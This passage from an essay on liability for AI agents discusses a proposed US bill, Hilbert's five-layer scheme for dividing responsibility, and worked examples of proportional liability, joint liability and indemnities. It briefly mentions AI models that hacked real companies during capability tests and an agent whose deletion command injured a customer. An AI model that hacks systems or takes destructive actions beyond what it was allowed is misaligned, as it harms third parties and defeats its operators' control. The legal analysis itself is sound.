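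The rule for operators is hard to apply because recklessness is normally a state of mind, and an agent doesn't have one that a court can examine. Hawley avoided this problem when he previewed the bill, writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Under that wording, a court could judge human conduct, such as giving an agent unnecessary credentials.

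The security tests that reached real companies show how the bill might work. The AI companies were measuring how well their models could hack, so they could hardly deny knowing the models might do it. They had also switched off some of the usual safeguards. Irregular, which ran the test environment, might count as an operator. It and the AI companies could then both be liable for the same intrusion, and neither side could rely on the other to have checked the network. The bill would not help the diabetic customer, because the shop's agent used a valid credential and hacked nobody.

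The bill has not become law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, while Dickinson Wright calls it "announced". On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it among proposals, next to Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would also let people sue agent operators and developers over hacking. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

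Murphy's party, the Democrats, will then have majorities in both the House and Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), though the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, so a bill without support from many Republicans might not survive a veto.

### Hilbert's shares by layers of choice

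Martin Hilbert, a social scientist at the University of California, Davis, proposes a general method for dividing responsibility. He argues that every machine-learning system contains human choices at five layers. People choose the goal that training optimises, the data and corrections used in training, where and with what safeguards to deploy the system, and what to ask it to do. Afterwards, they have to watch and correct it.

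Hilbert asks which choices belong to each party, whether those choices caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility follows. A party's share grows with how specifically it intended the output and with what it knew or should have known.

He compares an AI model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker chooses the sides and how likely each one is, but not how a particular throw lands. A model developer can therefore be responsible for making harmful deletions too likely, even if it didn't foresee the shop's deletion. This is a reasonable reply to Andreas Matthias's worry about learning machines, except for harms that nobody could have expected.

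Hilbert's scheme fits the agent stack less well. Its layers describe how an AI system is made and used, so they have no obvious place for a database host that only runs commands. Its emphasis on specific intentions could also count against the employee, whose request came closest to the harmful command. Her lack of knowledge and control should reduce her share, but a court would have to give that lack considerable weight to keep her from becoming a moral crumple zone.

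Hilbert admits that it is hard to prove each company's contribution when several build one system. He suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, which he says makes each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. But American courts generally hold polluters jointly liable for the whole clean-up unless one can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Hilbert also accepts joint liability when several parties' choices cause a harm that nobody can divide among them, and the customer's hospital stay is probably such a case.

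Hilbert's claim that American courts are converging on his principle needs some caution, because several of the rulings he relies on only let a lawsuit continue. He describes *Mobley v. Workday* as holding the company that used the software liable, but the court had only allowed a claim against the software's supplier to proceed. Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

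### Which rule makes someone act

In the earlier example, the host's undo period would cost 40,000 euros a year and prevent two injuries a year of 100,000 euros each, so it is worthwhile for everyone together. But if the host pays only its 15% share of the damages, it expects to pay 30,000 euros a year without the undo period, so leaving it out is cheaper. Proportional shares can therefore reproduce the free-riding that Hal Varian described, even when the court calculates every share correctly.

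Under joint liability, the host still bears 30,000 euros a year if every company can pay and the court divides the loss by the same percentages afterwards. But if the shops that cause these injuries are usually bankrupt, the host's expected payment doubles to 60,000 euros, and the undo period becomes the cheaper choice. Joint liability also gives wealthy suppliers a reason to check their customers' safeguards or require insurance. However, it can be harsh on a company with a small share of the fault, and might drive away a small framework author that can't afford the risk.

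Both rules work better if the share depends on who neglected an assigned duty. In this example, the host builds the undo period once its share exceeds 20% (40,000/200,000). If a law, industry standard or contract had made the undo period the host's job, a court would have good reason to assign the host more than 20%. The other layers would also have less reason to build expensive substitutes for a safeguard that the host can build for much less.

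As with reputation, poor tracing weakens the incentive. If investigators can show the host's part in only half of the injuries, the host won't act until its share exceeds 40%.

### Why an indemnity does not bind an outsider

Suppliers' terms often require an indemnity from the operator, but it generally binds only the companies that agreed to it. Suppose the shop has promised to indemnify the model developer, and the diabetic customer wins 100,000 euros from the developer in court. The developer has to pay her itself and then ask the shop for reimbursement. If the shop has only 10,000 euros left, the developer bears the remaining 90,000.

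The indemnity still affects who takes precautions. A developer has less reason to train its model to ask before deleting if its customers can reliably reimburse it, and the shop that pays can't change the training. The Product Liability Directive prevents companies from limiting their liability to the injured person by contract, but largely lets them divide the cost among themselves.

Limits on liability work in a similar way. Suppose the contract between the host and the shop caps the host's liability at one year's fees, which come to 1,200 euros. The customer isn't a party to that contract, so the cap doesn't reduce what she can claim from the host. But if she sues only the shop, the shop may have to pay her 100,000 euros and may recover no more than 1,200 from the host.
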